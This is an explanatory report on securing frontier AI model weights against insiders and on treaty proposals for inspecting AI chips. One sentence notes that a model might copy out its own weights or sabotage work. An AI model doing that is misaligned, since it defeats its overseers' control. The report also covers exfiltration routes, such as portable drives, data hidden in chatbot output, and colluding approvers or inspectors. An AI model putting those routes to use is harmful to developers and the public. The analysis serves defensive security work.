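No public case appears to show an employee of a leading AI developer stealing the weights of one of its frontier models (the most capable of their time). Two leaks came close. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. RAND cites both leaks and counts one known case, "and arguably two", of an irreversible leak of a leading model.

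In both leaks, the copy seems to have come from someone outside the company who had received it with permission. The person who leaked Mistral's model was an insider at the customer, so vetting Mistral's own staff would not have stopped him. A developer that gives weights to a customer gives up custody of that copy, much as Super Micro gave up custody of the servers it delivered to Company-1.

The absence of a known theft by staff is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never hears of the vast majority of operations by the best-resourced states.

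### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff of AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. It then defined five security levels (SLs) based on the kind of attacker a system at each level should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table shows the parts most relevant to insiders.

| Level | Attacker to stop | Staff and access | Physical access | Independent layers of security |
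|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic training; a log of access | Ordinary cloud data centres | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff devices | Guards; a log of visitors | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme | Guarded or locked at all times; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Two |
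| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Occasional integrity tests of staff; vetting of investors | More guards; a log of all access; no personal devices nearby | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection for executives and for people who handle sensitive material | Supervision of everyone who enters; routine device inspections | Eight |

RAND's security levels address insiders only from SL3 up. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, so a company can fully meet SL2 and still be vulnerable to any employee who wants to sell the weights.

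Recruiting an insider is easier than many managers think, because the recruiter need not say whom he works for. RAND notes that he can claim to represent whatever the employee would like to help, such as a campaign for openness if the employee thinks the company is too secretive. That employee is partly a deceived insider, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide uses the term, and might pass every background check.

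RAND also lists a route that it calls "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of the executives cooperate with the outsider. Most of the measures in the table would do little against this, because the executives choose who gets access and who reads the logs. At SL4 the company should have a security team with the power to refuse compromises on security that other parts of the company want, but the same executives appoint that team. The power to refuse could have helped Super Micro's compliance officers, whose holds on shipments did not last.

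SL5, the highest level, is still a goal. RAND said in 2024 that it was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

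*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn the top level into a standard for AI data centres. Its aims include protecting productivity as well as secrets. Everyday practice may be far behind. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, which would fail SL2.

Some valuable knowledge can't be put behind a locked interface. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to the methods and design know-how that improve models. This knowledge is spread across code, messages and people's heads. An employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation or by letting someone see a screen, and a limit on outgoing data does little to prevent that. Ding's documents included some knowledge of this kind.

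### How many people need access

Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one person tries is 63 per cent if 1,000 people have access and 2 per cent if 20 do. In practice, the risk with 20 people is somewhat higher, because a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on them.

RAND's experts argued more about how many people should have access to a model's weights than about almost anything else. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts that number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile, since researchers work with the models every day.

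Most researchers, however, do not need to read the weights. They can send the model questions, or adjust it with new training data, through a program that returns results without releasing the file. RAND recommends such copy-resistant interfaces from SL3 upwards and thinks they considerably ease the conflict between security and research access. They also move the risk to the people who write and maintain the interface, who are fewer and easier to watch.

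A second person has to approve sensitive actions, such as moving the weights to a new data centre. As with the two-person rule for cipher keys, the second person adds little protection if the first can recruit him. When approval is given on a screen, someone who receives forty routine requests a day may approve the forty-first without reading it, and an administrator who runs the approval system may be able to supply both approvals himself.

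### A terabyte at a gigabyte a day

Weights are much bigger than Walker's key lists, which helps their custodian. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte. If the company lets no more than 1 gigabyte a day leave the secure part of its network, then:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a day = 1,000 days

That is about two years and nine months, and the model would probably be out of date by then. Compressing the weights to half a byte each before stealing them would shorten the time to 500 days but reduce the model's quality somewhat.

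A slow theft gives the security staff many chances to notice. If they have a 1 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, the thief has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 days and a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. This assumes that each day is an independent chance, which overstates the chance of detection if the thief uses a method that the staff can't recognise. Catching him halfway is also more useful than it was with uranium, because half of a model's weights are of little use, whereas half a stolen batch of uranium is still usable.

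The limit has to cover the whole secure area. If each employee has a separate allowance of 1 gigabyte, ten conspirators can finish copying the weights in 100 days.

Outgoing data is harder to limit for a public chatbot, which has to send answers to its users. Suppose a service writes 100 billion tokens a day, or about 400 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1 per cent of that text would move 4 gigabytes a day and could copy one terabyte of weights in 250 days. RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The first view could be right for a research network with little outgoing traffic, and the second for a busy public service.

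None of this slows down somebody with a portable drive. One terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Good portable drives can reach 1 gigabyte a second, and at that speed the copy takes about 17 minutes.

### Drives, visitors and keys

The custodian therefore has to control physical access as well. A storekeeper can't count the copies of a file but can count drives, because they have serial numbers. A company can register every drive that has held the weights, destroy failed ones on site with two people watching, and disable the sockets on its servers. Under the last two rows of RAND's table, nobody may bring a device near the machines at SL4, and everyone who enters at SL5 has an escort, including those with approved access.

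Many AI companies rent their data centres, so the technicians who replace the drives often work for another firm, and the developer doesn't vet them.

Encryption reduces what such a technician can steal. If the company encrypts the stored weights and keeps the key elsewhere, a stolen drive is useless without the key. The usual weakness is that a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and anyone who controls the machine can then read them from its memory.

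Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of its hardware, which the machine's administrators can't read. The processor has to prove by attestation that it is genuine and is running approved software before the key server releases the key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next important step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

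Even then, some insiders could still divert the weights. An engineer who can change the approved software could write a version that sends the weights out, and the processor's attestation would still be accurate. Whoever controls the keys can release them to the wrong machine, and a person with both the key and the encrypted file can copy both. The Navy had the same problem in the 1960s, but here it is smaller because a company can guard a short key far more closely than a terabyte of weights.

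### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a *Responsible Scaling Policy* that ties security measures to a model's capabilities. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the policy's third level, ASL-3. About a week earlier, it amended the policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop. The broad definition included anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights, or with the ability to request more access.

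RAND's third security level (SL3) is meant to stop insiders, so the amended ASL-3 was a weaker commitment than SL3 despite the matching number. The exclusion meant that Anthropic no longer promised to stop the employees best placed to steal the weights. Its announcement of ASL-3 did describe approval by a second person for access to weights and limits on the rate of outgoing data, both of which hinder insiders.

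In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and withdrew its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, a known weakness in its defenses against insiders might appear in a risk report, but that alone would not require the company to pause development.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's levels, recommending higher ones for more capable models, up to roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI has put less of its security policy in RAND's terms. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had divided sensitive projects so that staff could discuss them only with colleagues on the same project, kept some systems offline and added fingerprint checks to certain rooms. Separating projects is an old way to limit what an insider knows, and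 it would have reduced the files an engineer in Ding's position could open.

These promises are difficult to compare because one company names an attacker it will defend against, another names a security level, and a third has let a newspaper describe its security measures. Each company also judges its own compliance, like a data centre that writes its own inventory logs.

### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about staff. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. Its security provisions apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

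Under the Code, signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. They should train staff to recognise insider threats and run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. They should also keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, use encryption, and keep intruders and unauthorised devices out of the premises. Signatories may substitute other measures if they achieve the same objective.

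Under the Code, the model may also be an insider, since companies should guard against a model that copies out its own weights or sabotages their work. Background checks don't help against this threat, but a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or a model sends the data.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta declined. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a document describing their measures, so someone outside the company reads the plan. This is a weaker check than an inspection, as the allegedly forged leases in the Super Micro case suggest.

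### Export law and weights

American law briefly contained an export control written specifically for model weights. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that almost no model of the time exceeded. A company would have needed a licence to send such a model's weights abroad, with exceptions for some allies. The control did not apply to models whose weights anyone could download. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule two days earlier.

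Without their own entry on the control list, unpublished weights generally fall into the residual class, EAR99. An exporter still needs a licence to send them to an embargoed country, to most companies on the Entity List, or for certain military and weapons uses. The exporter probably doesn't need one to send them to an unlisted Chinese company for a civil purpose.

An employee who took weights to China would therefore most likely be charged with theft of trade secrets, as Ding was. That law doesn't apply when an owner chooses to send its own weights abroad, so only an export control could make such a transfer illegal. The end of the weights control therefore mainly affects companies willing to send their own weights abroad, and changes little for an employee who steals them.

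### Foreign employees and deemed exports

Part 734 of the export rules treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Showing someone a drawing or explaining it aloud can count as a release. If a Chinese citizen on a work visa is going to read semiconductor technology that needs a licence for China, his employer needs that licence before he opens the file.

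Under the deemed-export rule, US citizens, permanent residents, and people with refugee status or asylum are not foreign persons, even if they were born abroad. NDTV Profit reports that Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, a year before he began copying files. So the rule would not have required Google to get a licence before showing him documents, however strictly they were controlled.

The rule rarely matters for EAR99 weights, because the employer needs no licence for staff of most nationalities. It matters more to companies that also work with controlled chip or manufacturing technology.

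### Vetting by nationality

Some employers and politicians want to go further than the rule and bar citizens of China and other rival states from sensitive AI work. Critics object that this punishes people for their origin. US law also forbids most employers from discriminating in hiring by citizenship status or national origin, and export rules do not give companies general permission to do so. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks made unlawful demands of immigrant workers, such as asking permanent residents for foreign passports. The department had ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after complaints of bias against scientists of Chinese descent.

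The policy would also miss many insiders. John Walker was American, as were two of RAND's examples, Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. Ding would have passed a check only for foreign persons in the legal sense. A foreign intelligence service that knows the rule can recruit someone with the right passport, and colleagues who trust that person because of the passport may watch them less closely.

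The best reply is that some governments can put pressure on an employee, however loyal, by threatening relatives at home. RAND cites reports that China has coerced exiles and others abroad on an unmatched scale. An honest engineer with parents in Shanghai may face a threat that an equally honest colleague with parents in Ohio does not, and an employer would be careless to refuse to consider that difference in risk.

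Citizenship is a poor measure of exposure to foreign pressure. A naturalised American may have parents in Shanghai, and a Chinese citizen may have no close family there. An employer could ask everyone with access to weights about foreign pressure, debts and outside business interests, and offer help to anyone who reports a threat. Ding did not tell Google about his role in either Chinese company. If Google had put the question to all staff, he would at least have had to lie to hide those roles. Screening of any kind predicts betrayal poorly, so a limit on copying that applies to every employee is stronger protection. For example, Google could have blocked large uploads to personal cloud accounts regardless of nationality.

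## Proposals for international custody of AI chips, and whose staff would hold the keys

Company security plans and national export rules mostly assume that the local government wants to prevent diversion, but sometimes it may want the chips for itself. Guards and technicians at a data centre are subject to that government's laws, so it can order them to help and punish them if they refuse. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that states declare their AI chips to each other, or gather them at agreed sites, and let outsiders check them. Arms control is the best guide to how this might work, because its inspectors have long had to count things that belong to governments they don't trust.

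### How treaties inspect a state that may cheat

Nuclear non-proliferation treaties commit all but ten states to not acquiring nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the checks work. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and IAEA inspectors visit the declared sites to check building layouts and the material balance. Each site's own staff still guard the material and keep the accounts.

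Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state can reject individual inspectors. The agency's director general sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. If the state objects, either then or at any later time, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's board. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the agency's core group for the country.

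This right to refuse inspectors lets a state keep out someone it suspects of spying, but the state could also use it to find the equivalent of Super Micro's allegedly "friendly" auditor. Suppose one inspector in 20 is careless and the state knows which ones. With unlimited refusals it will eventually get a careless one, but with only three it sees at most four names, and its chance falls to about 19 per cent.

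Between visits, the agency relies on equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the agency's figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. A seal shows the next inspector whether someone has opened a container, but it doesn't prevent them from opening it. Plant staff walk past this equipment every day, so the agency has to be able to tell whether they have swapped a seal or altered a recording. In the European Union, it shares some equipment with Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate. If a seal breaks or a camera stops working, the agency may have to measure the material again, since the cause could be theft or a forklift accident.

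The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty used a simpler method. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of missiles, and each kept inspectors stationed outside one of the other's factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a relevant missile, but could not enter the plant. The treaty allowed such inspections for thirteen years.

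A banned missile had to pass inspectors from the rival government at the factory gate, so it hardly mattered whether the factory's workers were honest. But the method depends on size. A missile inspector can ignore a small van, which could hold hundreds of AI chips. Scher and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip can do. They would therefore start monitoring when a factory makes the chips and their memory, and continue through packaging, testing and sale until the chips are installed.

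### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared the fuel for its research reactors. IAEA inspectors regularly checked that fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found it in place. Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site and elsewhere in the country. Other governments learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

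The count of Iraq's declared fuel was correct, so nobody had to bribe an inspector. The Iraqi staff who knew about the undeclared buildings worked for the government that was hiding them, and had good reason to keep quiet. According to Baker, the IAEA's system at the time concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones, although in each case someone discovered the programme or the state gave it up before it produced a weapon.

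The main reform was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. States that accept it declare more, including some non-nuclear buildings next to nuclear ones. Inspectors can interview operators and can visit suspect sites with much less political difficulty. Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system. That is encouraging, but he also found at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and his list would not include a secret programme that had succeeded.

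The agency still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites. In 1993, after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production in North Korea, it asked for a special inspection, which North Korea refused. Other governments could reasonably take the refusal as a sign of cheating, but they still didn't know how much plutonium North Korea had.

### Who would guard, count and audit AI chips

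Baker's 2023 study considers rules on large AI training runs. Mechanisms built into the chips would help verify compliance, and inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the mechanisms were present and that nobody had tampered with them. He argues that, with enough preparation, the problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. He roughly estimates that the inspections would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less.

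*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if fully working, should be enough to verify compliance. Inspectors would also follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

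*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity number. It could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If someone diverted a chip, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors would check random entries in person, and an international agency could later inspect data centres.

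In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say governments should treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient. More enforcement officers would visit buyers, and tamper-evident cameras in data centres would show whether the declared chips were still there.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to stop anyone building superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks, before people know how to do it safely. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller groups of chips might have to move, but their owners would retain ownership and use them remotely. Each government would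 update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so that inspectors could watch.

| Proposal | Who guards the chips | Who counts them | Who audits the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker (2023) | Data-centre owners, apparently | The state, through declarations | Inspectors, helped by mechanisms in the chips |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | The owner's staff; for small clusters that analyse the evidence, both sides | The state, checked by sensors and random samples | Escorted foreign inspectors and national intelligence |
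| Belfield | The companies that hold them | Makers, sellers and resellers, through a registry | Random auditors, later perhaps an international agency |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The companies that hold them | Sellers, through licences and notices of resale | Enforcement officers, cameras and satellites |
| Scher and colleagues | The owners, under constant monitoring | Each government, through its register | A joint technical body, with separate American and Chinese checks |

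Under every proposal in the table, local staff do most of the guarding. An inspectorate large enough to replace them would be expensive, and few governments would let a foreign force control access to their data centres. The proposals differ more in who checks the local staff than in who does the guarding.

### A bribed local worker

Suppose a technician sells some chips and records them as broken. The plans by Hendrycks et al. and Scher et al. both require officials to verify that discarded chips are destroyed, so the technician would have to deceive or bribe those officials too. Under Belfield's plan, the technician's employer would be responsible for the missing chips, so it would have a good reason to catch him.

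Random audits, like return requests, catch large losses more easily than small ones. An auditor who checks 300 chips at random has a 95 per cent chance of asking for a missing one if 1 per cent are gone, but only about a 5 per cent chance if the technician has taken 16 out of 100,000. Belfield accepts that random audits won't catch everyone, because training a leading model takes so many chips. That is a sensible standard for national security, but it gives companies less protection against small thefts.

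Cameras would catch someone wheeling out a server, but replicas of the kind allegedly used at Company-1 can make it look on camera as if nothing is missing. An empty box is harder to pass off as a server when its power use is metered, so the sensors and chip checks in Baker and colleagues' plan would work better than cameras against a worker who replaces what he takes.

### A bribed inspector

An inspector can betray either side, by signing a false count for the host or by selling the host's secrets to a competitor or his own government. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, as Scher and colleagues note, but these penalties work only if the leaks are detected.

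Plans that rely on one visiting officer are the most exposed to a false report. The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues would at least provide camera feeds to compare with the officer's report, and Belfield's auditors could repeat a random sample of each other's checks. Baker and colleagues would collect evidence in several independent ways, so power readings could expose an inspector's false report. Baker's 2023 plan has a similar safeguard if the mechanisms in the chips report to somebody other than the inspector.

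Scher and colleagues would require an American and a Chinese inspector at the site to approve any medium-sized training run in writing. Mixed-nationality teams make collusion harder because each inspector has less reason to trust the other. In the earlier two-person example, a 20 per cent chance of recruiting an honest partner left about 0.4 per cent of pairs compromised. If choosing the partner from a rival country cut that chance to 1 per cent, about 0.03 per cent of pairs would be compromised.

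The host can also approach both inspectors itself. If each has a 10 per cent chance of accepting its offer, and they decide independently, it corrupts both only 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, at least one inspector has refused and can report the offer. When inspectors rotate, the host must try again with each new team, and its chance of corrupting three pairs in a row is one in a million. In practice, the host would do better, since it would look for inspectors with debts or with relatives within its reach. Its right to refuse inspectors would also help it, unless the treaty limited that right.

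### A host state that gives the orders

Holding the last recorded owner responsible doesn't help much if the host government is the diverter, because the host's own courts would have to punish a company for obeying the host. Belfield relies instead on participating countries cutting off the supply of new chips to a state that broke the rules. This is a strong threat to a country that buys its chips abroad, but a much weaker one to China, which makes some of its own. Belfield thinks an international agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency would have fewer hostile members, but it couldn't inspect China, the country that American officials worry about most.

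Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. One means they list is "well-placed or extorted insiders", who could tamper with training data or chip factories. A government that takes this threat seriously will be wary of letting foreign inspectors near its machines, because an inspector might be a saboteur. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues are more cautious, and think intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

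A site with 1,000 chips would be worth hiding because, by Scher and colleagues' figures, it could reach their treaty's limit on training in about 12 days. At the power use given earlier for AI servers, it would draw less than 2 megawatts before cooling, an amount a medium-sized factory might use. The electricity company's records could reveal the site, but the host may own the company, so the sensors need to be independent of both the host and the data centre.

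Baker and colleagues try to make such sensors acceptable to both sides. Both sides would use the same simple, public design. The host could scan the devices for hidden functions and take a random sample apart, and inspectors would check sealed enclosures for tampering. Where the two sides need a computer cluster to analyse the data, the inspecting side would run the machines inside, and the host would control what left the building. This divides custody between people with opposite interests, much as the INF Treaty did at the factory gate. But many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined attacker, and precise measurements could require one for every chip, or millions in total.

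The checks that rely on people could start sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If 287 people know about a violation and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is 18 per cent. A host state would keep the group small, choose loyal people and watch them, and AI may reduce how many people it needs.

Ordinary whistleblower laws offer little protection against a state that can imprison the whistleblower. Scher and colleagues propose that other countries offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and that the treaty override secrecy agreements that would stop them from reporting violations. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that a worker doesn't attract attention by asking for one. Employees could also see some of their employer's declarations,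 so that they could recognize false ones.

Scher and colleagues give inspectors the widest powers of the five proposals, but inspecting a suspected secret site would require the agreement of every member of an executive council. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, their model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. The draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, which would give a government a reason to hide a project on a military base.

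### Espionage, sovereignty and missing chips

The best argument against foreign inspectors is that some may be spies. American officials told reporters in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An inspector could also steal an AI company's model weights by carrying them out on a small drive.

Baker answers that states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy sites, and the Americans and Soviets told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. However, a location is much less useful to a thief than a copy of the weights. Escorts can stay with inspectors throughout a visit, and Belfield would limit inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, both of which would make spying harder. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code on site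 and report only whether it broke the rules. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust whoever built the AI inspector.

Objections to inspection on sovereignty grounds may partly ease with time. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, and early arms agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence. The IAEA did not settle on a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The Americans and Soviets, for example, allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Countries that import chips may still resent rules written by the countries that make the chips, and Belfield expects complaints from states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

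Some of the chips are already missing. Scher and colleagues say that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. A government that gathered 1 per cent of the lower figure in one place would have the 1,000-chip site described above. China's own register would not list those chips, so auditors would have to start from the makers' sales records, which might show where each chip was before it disappeared.

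Hidden chips are somewhat less worrying because, as Belfield argues, they go out of date within a few years and a stockpile soon falls behind. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, 1,000 old chips could do what had taken 9,000. A hidden stockpile therefore matters less if the danger is a rival getting ahead, which requires new chips, but matters more every year if the danger is anyone reaching a certain level of ability. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, although this is much harder to police than chips in a warehouse.

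### National tracking and joint custody

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that governments did not yet have the political will for their treaty. They suggest working towards it in stages, starting with countries tracking their own chips and publishing limited figures. Some official measures of 2026 are small steps in that direction. The Chip Security Act would make American chips sold abroad easier to check, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

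Neither of these national measures puts chips under joint custody. The American bill gives foreign inspectors no access to data centres in the United States. Malaysia would collect its figures from companies on its own territory, which could help it catch a dishonest company, but other governments would still have to trust the total it reported.
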